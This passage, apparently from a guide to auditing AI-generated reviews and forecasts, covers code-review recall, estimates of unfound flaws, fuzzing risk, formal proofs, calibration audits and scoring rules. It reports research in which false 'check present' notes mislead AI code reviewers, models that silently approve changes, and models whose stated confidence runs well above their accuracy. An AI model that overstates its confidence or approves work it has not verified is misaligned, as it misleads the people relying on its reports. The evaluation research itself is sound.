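| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1% to 48.0%) | 71.4% (57.6% to 82.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7% to 32.0%) | 36.7% (24.7% to 50.7%) |

Suppose one change in ten introduces a vulnerability of this kind. If GPT-5.5 reviews a change and finds nothing, the chance that it contains one falls from 10% to about 5%. After a clean review by Opus 4.7, it falls only to 8.4%. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures are poor estimates of what the best reviewers now find. A model that is good at judging a single change may also not be good at searching a whole codebase, or the reverse. Sonnet 4.6 was probably worse than GPT-5.5 at judging changes but seemed at least as good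 at searching a codebase, where it opened many more files.

Like those from any test on known items, these figures probably overstate recall on flaws that nobody has found. Permission flaws were also heavily over-represented among Airbnb's reports, so Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri had to rebalance the sample by judgement.

Such a test also doesn't show how many of the other findings are false. When Sonnet 4.6 searched a codebase and missed the target flaw, it reported an average of five other problems, some of which may have been real but unrecorded flaws. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri therefore measured only recall. They also warn that GPT-5.5 judged its own findings as well as those of other models, and that they had not checked its verdicts against human ones at scale.

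Liu and Böhme (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*. Their system, CREED, has a language model infer a developer's assumptions and then look for conditions under which they fail. It correctly explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities (78%), but many of its other reports also looked reasonable, so Liu and Böhme could not compute its rate of false alarms automatically. Instead, they calculated that a person would have to read 7.9 findings for each known flaw. They gave CREED the flawed function, so the 78% doesn't measure its ability to find that function in a large program.

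Liu and Böhme also ran CREED on the repaired version of each function, which any team can do. A reviewer that reports the same flaw before and after the fix probably based its report on something else in the code.

### Estimating unseen flaws from two reviewers

Two reviewers who work separately on the same code can provide an estimate without any known flaws. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 real flaws and reviewer B finds 15, and 10 of them are the same. B found half of A's flaws, so B's recall is about 50%. If B's 15 flaws are about half of all the flaws, there are about 30. The general formula is

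total flaws ≈ (A's flaws × B's flaws) / shared flaws

The reviewers have found 25 different flaws between them, so about 5 remain undiscovered. Ecologists call this method *capture-recapture* and use it to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If there were 43 flaws, two independent reviewers who found 20 and 15 would still have 10 or more in common about 5% of the time. So at 95% confidence, as many as 18 flaws could remain undiscovered.

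A worse problem is that reviewers are rarely independent. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri identified four classes of flaw that all three of their models consistently missed:

- errors in business rules, and ways to exhaust a system's resources;
- known vulnerabilities in third-party components;
- exposure of data that only the company's internal rules mark as sensitive;
- dangerous input that passes through several services before it does harm.

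If the program contains 20 more flaws of these kinds, the estimate from two such models will still be 30, although the true total is 50.

Flaws that are easy to find also distort the estimate, making it too low. Suppose the 10 shared flaws are all obvious. Then A found 10 hard flaws and B found 5, with none in common, so the formula divides by zero for hard flaws and the data give no upper limit on how many are left. The evaluator should estimate each class of flaw separately and treat a class without overlap as unmeasured. Reviewers with different specialities make the estimate too high, because they share few findings even when few flaws remain.

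*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers for most code changes. It cites research at Microsoft which concluded that human reviews rarely catch deep errors, so a colleague's approval is weak evidence too. Monperrus concedes that an unsure human will usually say so, while a language model may silently approve, and that a model may overlook the same mistakes that a related model makes when writing code. Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents to agree. This helps only with flaws that at least one agent can see, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri's evidence suggests that using models from different companies does not guarantee that one will.

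### Running the same reviewer again

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an AI reviewer's findings change from run to run. The reference list is the 44 findings that a rule-based vulnerability scanner sold by Snyk made in ten small JavaScript programs, so the scanner automatically scores 100%. Five configurations of Claude each reviewed every program five times.

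Of the 158 findings that matched Snyk's list, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 other findings, only 22 appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared in just one. Two developers who each ran the review once would have received noticeably different lists.

A finding that appears in every run may or may not be real, as two cases in the study show. In one program, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query, but the code only printed the query and returned an empty list, so there was no vulnerability. In another program, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that Snyk's tool had missed, and Tal and colleagues think it was probably real.

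Repeating a review helps catch flaws that the reviewer notices only some of the time. If each run has a one-in-five chance of catching a flaw, a single run misses it 80% of the time, and five runs all miss it 33% of the time. But repetition doesn't help with flaws the reviewer never notices. At its medium setting, Claude Opus 4.6 reported the same 25 matching findings in every run and always missed about a third of the reference list. An evaluator who treated two of these runs as independent reviewers would have found complete overlap and estimated that no flaws remained.

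### Notes that reassure the reviewer

AI reviewers often work from the output of a *static analyser*, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when that output is wrong. They gave models C and C++ functions with analyser-style notes. Some vulnerable functions had notes falsely stating that a missing check was present, and some repaired functions had notes falsely stating that a check was missing. The models could have refuted either kind of false note by reading the function.

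False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. They often failed to challenge false assurances. DeepSeek's chat model caught 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. Four of the seven models that Liu and Gao added later lost 13 to 19 points. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points in the models tested, which could be chance.

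Changing the instructions did not reliably help. The most promising wording, which presented assurances as claims to verify, failed when Liu and Gao tested it on new functions. Checking each note in a separate call and then showing the reviewer which ones were false regained 12 points for one model and about half as much for a second, though the second gain was not statistically significant. The study covered only isolated functions and eleven configurations from four Chinese companies, so false assurances may mislead other models less.

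When a reviewer uses an analyser, a no-finding report depends on every assurance the analyser gave, including any wrong ones, so the reviewer should list the tool results it relied on. An earlier clean report can mislead in the same way, so a second reviewer should not see it before finishing their own search. Otherwise, the overlap between the two reviews will be meaningless.

### Residual risk in random testing

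Much security testing uses a *fuzzer*, a program that generates huge numbers of inputs, runs the software on each and checks for crashes. A week of fuzzing without a crash does not show that the software is safe. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method from ecology to estimate how much assurance such a run provides.

An ecologist who has caught many insects and keeps finding species represented by a single specimen can expect more species to turn up. Böhme treats each input as an insect and each behaviour of the program, such as the path it takes through the code, as a species. If n is the number of inputs run and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, then

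chance that the next input shows a new behaviour ≈ f₁ / n

If you set aside one of the n inputs at random, the chance that no other input showed its behaviour is f₁/n, because f₁ of the inputs showed a behaviour that occurred only once. The next input is almost equivalent to the one you set aside, so its chance of showing a new behaviour is about the same. In Böhme's worked figures, 447 behaviours occurred once in 63.6 million inputs, so the chance was about 1 in 142,000.

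If every crash that the fuzzer has not yet caused would show up as a new behaviour, the same figure is an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. The tester should choose which behaviours to count so that this condition holds. But counting only crashes would give 0 / n after a clean run, which would make the risk look like zero.

The formula assumes that inputs are random draws, but modern fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that triggered interesting behavior. Böhme ran one such fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with longer runs, though he describes the study as preliminary.

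*Residual risk* here is the risk per input, so it can make the overall danger look much smaller than it is. If it is 1 in 100 million, an attacker who tries 100 million inputs can expect to find up to one new behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers whose resources are similar to or less than the tester's and whose fuzzer is no more efficient, and recommends that security certificates state such conditions. Like the random tests of the bank's assistant, the estimate does not cover inputs that an attacker designs.

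### Flaws that a filter threw away

Reviews of large codebases, like document reviews, usually have several stages at which something can be lost. Li and colleagues sampled the discarded material at two stages of their review. One filter removed findings that looked harmless. None of 50 random discards was a real flaw, but the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Another filter removed 15,320 packages before any detailed analysis. Of 200 chosen at random, 1 was vulnerable, so the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. At that rate, the filter would have removed more than 350 vulnerable packages, while the whole review confirmed only 315.

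A more targeted search of the 15,320 put the number missed at about 39. Nearly all were missed because the filter skipped two types of JavaScript file. Li and colleagues added those types and confirmed 32 more vulnerable packages. They never sampled the packages that passed the first filter but triggered no finding in the next analysis, and they say they cannot put a limit on what that stage missed.

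The same study also tested whether a language model could replace the people who sorted real flaws from false alarms. A model given the lines around each suspicious piece of code kept 90.5% of the real flaws, but one given the whole function kept only 63.5%. Anyone who receives a clean report from a pipeline with such a filter should ask to see a sample of what the filter rejected.

### Old code with a clean record

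Developers often trust old code because many people have used and examined it for years without finding a problem. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) described flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in such code. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have since fixed both.

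The FFmpeg flaw also shows a limit of the residual-risk formula. If testers define a behaviour as the set of lines that run, an input that triggers a fault in a line that earlier tests have already run may not count as a new behaviour, in which case the estimate doesn't cover it.

A month earlier, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in 2025.

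Anthropic sells these models and chose which successes to describe. It doesn't say how many old programs Claude searched without finding anything, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often a long clean record hides a serious flaw. They do show that 27 years of searching can have almost no chance of finding a particular flaw if the searchers all look in similar ways. The code's age is therefore a poor substitute for a list of who searched it and how.

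### What a formal proof covers

A *formal proof* about software is an argument that a program has a stated property on every input, written in a language that a proof checker can verify. Its strength doesn't depend on how hard anyone searched for bugs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. With Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Smith (2026) gives the length of the proofs in the title, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*. No person could read that much, but the checker makes reading it unnecessary.

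Claude proved something much narrower than "these libraries have no vulnerabilities". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs concern 239 *entry points*, small test programs that pass an input to part of a library. For any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proof covers all of those inputs, of which a fuzzer would try only a tiny fraction.

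The guarantee covers only what that statement specifies, so it excludes larger inputs and parts of a library that no entry point uses. It applies to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor found in few phones or laptops, and running on a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found, so the proof covers the repaired version but not copies people installed earlier.

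Many vulnerabilities also cause no crash. Of the 50 recent flaws in Liu and Böhme's test, 40 were semantic errors, such as a payment system that failed to check whether a user was allowed to cancel a payment. A program with that flaw can handle every input without crashing, so a correct proof that it doesn't crash would not rule the flaw out.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Their company sells that service, but there are cases that support their claim. Böhme mentions the theft of $31 million from the Ethereum blockchain in 2017. Mathematicians had verified the protocol, but the thief used a flaw in the program that implemented it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but draws little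 confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean such different things by it.

When a report relies on a formal proof, the evaluator should check what was proved, as with a proof in mathematics. They should confirm that the proved statement covers the version and the parts of the software that people use, list every assumption about the hardware and the operating system, and identify any harmful behaviours the statement would still allow. To look for those behaviours, the evaluator still needs a reviewer whose recall, the share of real bugs they find, is known.

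## Auditing calibration across many claims

Airbnb's rule that AI reviewers leave out findings below 70% confidence works only if the stated confidence roughly matches how often findings are real. The rule discards real findings if those rated just below 70% are nearly always right, and it does little to prevent false alarms if those rated above 70% are usually wrong.

As with a forecast, one outcome can't show whether a stated probability was right, because a claim correctly given an 80% chance of being true can still turn out false. Calibration is a property of whatever produces the probabilities, so it has to be checked across many claims. If a system states a thousand claims at 80%, and each does have an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, between 775 and 825 of them will be true about 95% of the time. If only 700 are true, the system was overconfident, although the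 total doesn't show which claims deserved a lower probability.

### The procedure

1. Define the population before looking at any results. Write down which system, which period and which kinds of claim the audit covers, and what counts as one claim.
2. Get a probability for every claim in the population, asking for it in the same words each time, and store the answers.
3. Draw a random sample and have someone who can't see the probabilities establish whether each claim is true.
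4. Group the sampled claims by stated probability, using groups fixed in advance.
5. In each group, compare the share of true claims with the average stated probability.

Suppose a sample of 400 claims contains 200 that the system stated at 90%, and 164 of these are true. That is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of

82% ± 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200)

or about 77% to 87%. The interval doesn't include 90%, so the system is overconfident at this level. If its 90% had been accurate, a result this low would occur about once in 2,500 audits.

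As with omitted facts, the real uncertainty is larger if the errors cluster in a few reports, so the evaluator should take a few claims from each of many reports.

The best way to divide the sample among confidence groups depends on what the audit is meant to measure. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 exam questions with known answers, of which it got 80.5% right. With 200 graded answers, taking equal numbers from each confidence group gave a typical error of 4.6 points in the estimate of overall accuracy. Sampling each group in proportion to its size cut this to 2.5 points, because GPT-5.5 was highly confident about most questions and the equal split graded too many of the rare unsure answers. But someone who wants to know whether claims given 60% confidence are right 60% of the time needs extra claims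 from that group, and can weight the results by group size when estimating overall accuracy.

Gaps like the one in the example are common. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports tests of systems from six AI companies, in which OpenAI's system stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Choi and colleagues also gave eight models exam questions with pictures. All eight were overconfident, by as much as 59.6 points. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated on their text questions, was 10.1 points too confident on the questions with pictures. An AI forecaster examined in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) was nearly calibrated below 50%, but its 93% forecasts were correct only 70% of the time.

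The share of wrong answers given with high confidence is a popular measure, but it is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it looks. In *Clean Scores*, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80. For a perfectly calibrated system that states 90% for everything, the figure would be 100%. To judge calibration, the evaluator needs the number of right answers at each confidence level as well as the number of wrong ones.

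### Brier score and log score

A single number makes it easier to compare two systems. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. The *log score* is the average of ln(p) for true claims and ln(1 − p) for false ones. It is never above zero, and higher is better. The two scores differ most when a system is nearly certain and wrong.

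| Probability stated for a claim that proves false | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

If a system gives a single false claim a probability of 100%, its log score is minus infinity, however well it does on the others. Its Brier score can't be worse than 1 on any claim.

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so. Suppose a forecaster believes that a claim has probability q of being true, and states p. The expected Brier score is

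q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The log score is also strictly proper.

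Reasonable-looking scores can fail this test. If the score were the absolute difference between p and y, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a difference of 0.42 from saying 70% and only 0.30 from saying 100%, so forecasters scored this way would learn to claim certainty.

### Why the base rate is calibrated and nearly useless

Suppose that the sample of 400 claims had these results.

| Stated probability | Claims | True | Share true |
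|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 164 | 82% |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 50% | 100 | 36 | 36% |

Of the 400 claims, 260 (65%) are true, which is the *base rate*. A system that gave every claim a 65% probability of being true would be perfectly calibrated on this sample. A reader would know how many errors to expect but not which claims were more likely to be wrong.

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score so that this difference becomes visible:

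Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that are true, weighted by group size. Lower is better, despite the name. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the base rate, weighted the same way, so it is high when those shares differ a lot between groups. *Uncertainty* is the base rate multiplied by (1 − the base rate), so it depends only on the claims.

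| Probabilities stated | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70% and 50%, as in the sample | 0.0106 | 0.0361 | 0.2275 | 0.2020 |
| 65% for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| 82%, 60% and 36%, the shares true | 0 | 0.0361 | 0.2275 | 0.1914 |

The overconfident system scores better than the calibrated one because its probabilities separate more trustworthy claims from less trustworthy ones. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the terms are differences between rows like these. Reliability is how much the system's score would improve if each probability were replaced with the share of claims that were true at that probability, 0.2020 − 0.1914. Resolution is how much better those corrected probabilities score than the base rate, 0.2275 − 0.1914.

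Poor reliability is the easier problem to fix, because the user can read the system's 90% as 82%. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that no such correction improves resolution. The gain in the last row is too optimistic, because the same claims are used to correct the probabilities and to measure the improvement. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* describes this bias. The evaluator should test the corrected probabilities on a fresh sample.

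Many papers report only the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the stated probability and the share of claims that are true, weighted by group size. Here it is 10 points for the overconfident system and zero for the system that always states 65%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes the same problem. Expected calibration error is also not a proper score, so a forecaster can sometimes lower it by misstating probabilities. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) give an example in which every event has its own probability between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who states each probability exactly never repeats a number, so each event is its own group, and the share true in that group is either 0% or 100%. The measured error is therefore at least 33 points, while stating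 50% every time brings it close to zero.

Their remedy splits the predictions at a random point into a lower and an upper set, squares the difference between the sum of the probabilities and the number of true claims in each set, and averages the result over all cutting points. Honest probabilities minimise this measure. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no exact equivalent exists when a forecaster sees each outcome before making the next prediction. An audit can avoid the problem by reporting the Brier score next to the calibration error. This matters most if somebody pays the system for the probabilities it states.

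### Easy claims and hidden subgroups

Adding trivial claims can make an overconfident system look calibrated. Of the 200 claims stated at 90%, 164 are true, or 82%. Adding 200 claims such as "Paris is in France", also stated at 90% and all true, brings the total to 364 of 400, or 91%. That figure hides the overconfidence in the claims that readers care about. As with a spot-check, the evaluator should remove trivial claims first.

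Easy claims also improve the Brier score by lowering the uncertainty term, so Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores from different sets of cases without great care. A common adjustment is to report the improvement over always predicting the base rate on the same claims, which is 11% in the example (1 − 0.2020/0.2275). Gneiting and Raftery add that such adjusted scores are generally not proper, so the scores are better for making comparisons than for setting rewards.

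A system with good overall calibration can also be badly wrong on a subgroup. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a program that uses an AI coding agent's first steps to predict whether it will succeed. Cao applied the program to ten agents, each time after training it only on others. Most agents differed little, and the test for a general problem found none. But the predicted chance of success for GPT-5 mini was about 14 points too high, and the predicted chance of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 11 points too high. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the thresholds. A second set of tasks confirmed neither error, because the program's confidence was never high enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini and the error for Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet Cao's preset criterion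 for persistence.

An evaluator should choose the subgroups in advance, for example by subject, type of claim or the system that wrote it. With 20 subgroups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look miscalibrated even if none is.

Calibrated claims also don't guarantee a reliable report. A report of 20 independent claims, each correctly stated at 95%, has only a 36% chance of containing no errors. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) describes a filter that used pooled results from many answers to decide which claims to keep. It slightly raised the share of correct claims, but every answer still contained at least one wrong claim. Setting the filter's threshold by whole answers instead of pooled results met every target.

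### Too few claims in a group

If 18 of 20 claims stated at 90% are true, the share matches the stated confidence, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. Small groups can also make a well-calibrated system look miscalibrated. Even if the system's 90% is exactly right, the share of true claims will differ from 90% by about five points on average in a group of 20, and by under two points in a group of 200.

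Choi and colleagues left groups of fewer than 20 answers out of their charts of calibration gaps. Twenty is a sensible minimum for a chart but far too few to judge whether a group is well calibrated. Estimating a share of correct claims near 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 claims. An evaluator with fewer can merge neighbouring groups, as long as the merging doesn't depend on the results.

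### Grading errors and missing numbers

A true claim marked false looks like overconfidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and used a program to match the answers to a list. The program rejected "Hazell" where the list had "James Hazell". After the team reviewed the answers marked wrong and dropped one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for one model and from 88% to 91.9% for the other. They did not review the answers marked right, so their corrections could only raise the figures.

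Their second test had 100 claims from short biographies, each with its own probability. An AI judge compared the claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted, but 15 of these labels were wrong. In the end, 83 claims were supported, 5 were contradicted and 12 could not be settled. Between 83% and 95% of the claims are true, depending on those 12, so a system that states 90% could be either overconfident or underconfident. Five errors are too few to show how confident the model is when it is wrong.

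An imperfect AI judge distorts the whole comparison. On the questions with pictures, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Suppose it graded a system that was perfectly calibrated. Claims stated at 90% would seem to be right 80% of the time, and claims stated at 20% would seem to be right 49% of the time. If s is the share of true claims that the judge accepts and a the share of false ones, the evaluator can recover the true share in a group:

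share true = (share accepted − a) / (s − a)

People must still grade enough claims to estimate s and a. Choi and colleagues calculated that this would take fewer human labels than grading a random sample directly for only 6 of 56 model-judge pairings on text questions, and for none on questions with pictures.

Calibration can't be measured for claims marked only "probably", because the word doesn't give a numerical probability. In the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research's table of methods for checking weather forecasts, the probabilistic methods apply to forecasts with a number but not to worded outlooks. An evaluator can still group claims by word and report that, say, 71% of those marked "probably" were true. This helps readers interpret the word based on past claims, but it doesn't show whether the writer was overconfident.

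A model's stated confidence in an answer it has already given depends on how the question is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each model's answers fixed and asked for its confidence in different but equivalent ways, including asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and for 4% to 9% of the answers it crossed an 80% threshold. The audit should therefore use the same wording as the live system.

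### When live claims differ from the audited ones

Calibration measured on one kind of claim may not carry over to another. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked four language models to recommend items from different catalogues and checked whether the items existed there. For films, between 0.6% and 2.7% of the recommendations were not in the catalogue, and the models were underconfident. The same models were overconfident when recommending toys, where 49% to 61% of the recommendations were not in the catalogue.

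The evaluator should draw the sample from claims that people use and repeat the audit when the model, the subject or the users change. A shift in the mix of stated probabilities is an early warning that can be detected without grading any claims, but it can't reveal a change in how often claims the system rates 90% likely turn out to be true.

### Training a model on different scoring rules

Honest probabilities are the best report under every strictly proper scoring rule. In August 2026, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether it still matters which of these rules a developer uses in training (*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*). They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, and collected 8,041 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. Each question came with articles published before a cutoff date. All the events had already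 resolved, whereas ForecastBench tests AI systems on unresolved questions.

The team trained the model on 7,076 questions. For each one, the model wrote eight answers ending in a probability, and training made it more likely to give the answers that scored above the average of the eight. The team ran the training five times, changing only the scoring rule. They used the Brier, log and spherical scores, all standard rules, and two Beta scores, one giving more weight to low probabilities and one to probabilities near 50%. They tested each resulting model on the other 965 questions, with five forecasts per question.

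| Rule used in training | Brier score | Log score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 |

In the test questions, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The original model improved on that score by 9% and the best trained model by 19%. All five rules helped, though the one that concentrates on probabilities near 50% hardly improved calibration.

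Training on either the Brier score or the log score gave the best result on that score, but the lead on the Brier score was only 0.0005. When the team repeated both conditions with three random starting points each, the log-trained models had the better average on both scores, 0.1651 against 0.1662 on the Brier score and −0.5126 against −0.5242 on the log score. Their average calibration error was also lower, 0.043 against 0.066, but the ranges overlapped, with the worst log-trained model at 0.063 and the best Brier-trained model at 0.059.

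A statistical model that splits forecasting errors into bias, noise and lack of information showed a more consistent difference. The Brier-trained models' forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained models' forecasts had less bias and noise. The Brier-trained models are probably better for ranking claims by how much checking they need, and the log-trained models for acting on one forecast at a time.

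The study covers one model, one set of training settings and one type of question. The other three rules had a single run each, so small differences between them may be chance. The models' answers were up to seven times as long under one rule as under another, so they didn't use equal amounts of computing.

### Repairing a confidence score

In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (October 2026), Dey, Kumar and colleagues separated three tasks that people often treat as one: correcting a confidence score, deciding whether to adopt the correction, and looking for remaining errors.

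Suppose a system gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but all its wrong answers confuse minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, but anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every mistake. If the system had stated 90% instead, correcting that to 80% would improve the Brier score only from 0.17 to 0.16. No adjustment based only on the stated confidence could lower it further, because right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

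To correct scores when nobody has graded answers of the new kind, they train a second predictor, called a *probe*, on graded answers of the old kind, and have it estimate how likely each new answer is to be correct. They then fit a curve that maps the original scores to the probe's estimates without changing the order of the answers. The probe can misjudge individual answers, provided its errors cancel out among answers with the same score.

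In six tests with two small models, where the subject, task or difficulty changed, this correction reduced the Brier score by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with a curve fitted to the old graded answers. Using the probe's estimates directly worked better in all six, so the corrected curve is mainly useful for systems that can pass on only the original score. In other tests, on harder mathematics problems, the correction helped one model overall but made its score worse on the prealgebra questions. For the other model, it did no better than a curve fitted to the old labels. It also failed to beat the simpler method when the team reworded problems or added irrelevant facts.

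To decide whether to adopt a correction, the team compares the old and new scores on freshly graded answers, keeping a running total like the one in a risk-limiting election audit. Each graded question multiplies the total by more than 1 if the new score did better on it and by less than 1 if it did worse. The team adopts the new score only if the total passes a limit fixed in advance. In 47,400 replays of this decision on stored results, the test adopted a correction that really was better 42.95% of the time, compared with 15.09% for a standard alternative. The team found no case in which the test adopted a worse one.

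A better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having a human review it, so the user accepts answers with a score of at least 90%. One correction lowered a model's highest score on any mathematics answer from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted fell from 73% to zero. In 23 of 24 settings with another score, thresholds based on the correction led to higher average losses than thresholds fitted directly to the original score. Someone who uses a score to decide what to review should therefore test the review rule itself.

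Dey and colleagues test whether the remaining errors are linked to features of the questions that the score doesn't reflect. They count all the answers to one question as a single observation because they tend to share mistakes. In a simulation where two subgroups had opposite errors that cancelled out at every score level, this test detected the problem and a test based on the score alone did not. Most of the experiments used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than current leading systems, and the team used language models for some of the grading. The test can detect only errors linked to the features the evaluator gives it, so a clean result doesn't rule out others.

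## Judging a forecast before its outcome is known

A calibration audit uses claims whose outcomes are already known. The Norland forecast gives a 70% chance that the ministry's report for 2030 will show a national mean at or below the limit, and the outcome won't be known until June 2031. Someone who has to act on the forecast now can examine the forecast itself and the forecaster's record on other questions.

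### Four checks on the forecast itself

1. Find the date on which the question resolves and the rule that decides the outcome.
2. Compare the probability with the base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened.
3. Verify the facts that the forecast rests on.
4. Ask the forecaster for probabilities on related questions, and see whether they fit together.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduced FABENCH, a test for AI forecasters whose questions show what a good rule for settling a forecast looks like. One question asks whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. It names the source, an Office for National Statistics release on 13 August, and specifies first estimates for both quarters because statisticians revise such figures.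 The Norland forecast names a report and a due date, but it should also cover what happens if the ministry changes the limit or stops publishing.

If 8 of 20 comparable countries met a similar limit on time, the base rate is 40%, and a forecaster who says 70% needs a reason for the other 30 points. Another sensible choice of countries might give 55%, so it helps to try more than one group.

Base rates are harder to beat than they look. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and did not let the models search. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better). Giving every question the same probability, equal to the share that resolved "yes", would have scored about 0.216, and the smaller of two Qwen models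 did worse. No forecaster could have known the exact share beforehand, so the comparison slightly favors the base rate.

Verified quotations can confirm many of the facts behind a forecast, but a forecaster can still misuse a true fact. Wang and colleagues traced the errors of AI agents on FABENCH and found that some trusted a launch window relayed on social media over a newer official statement, while others applied one coin's production timeline to a different coin.

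### Probabilities that can't all be right

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on Saturday and a 50% chance of rain on Saturday or Sunday. Rain on Saturday counts as rain on Saturday or Sunday, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. At least one of them is wrong, whether or not it rains.

Treating the probabilities as prices shows how large the error is. A gambler sells the forecaster a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains on Saturday, and buys from the forecaster a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains on either day. If it rains on Saturday, the two payouts cancel out and the gambler keeps 10 cents. The gambler also keeps 10 cents if the weekend is dry, and makes $1.10 if it rains only on Sunday. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when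 nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

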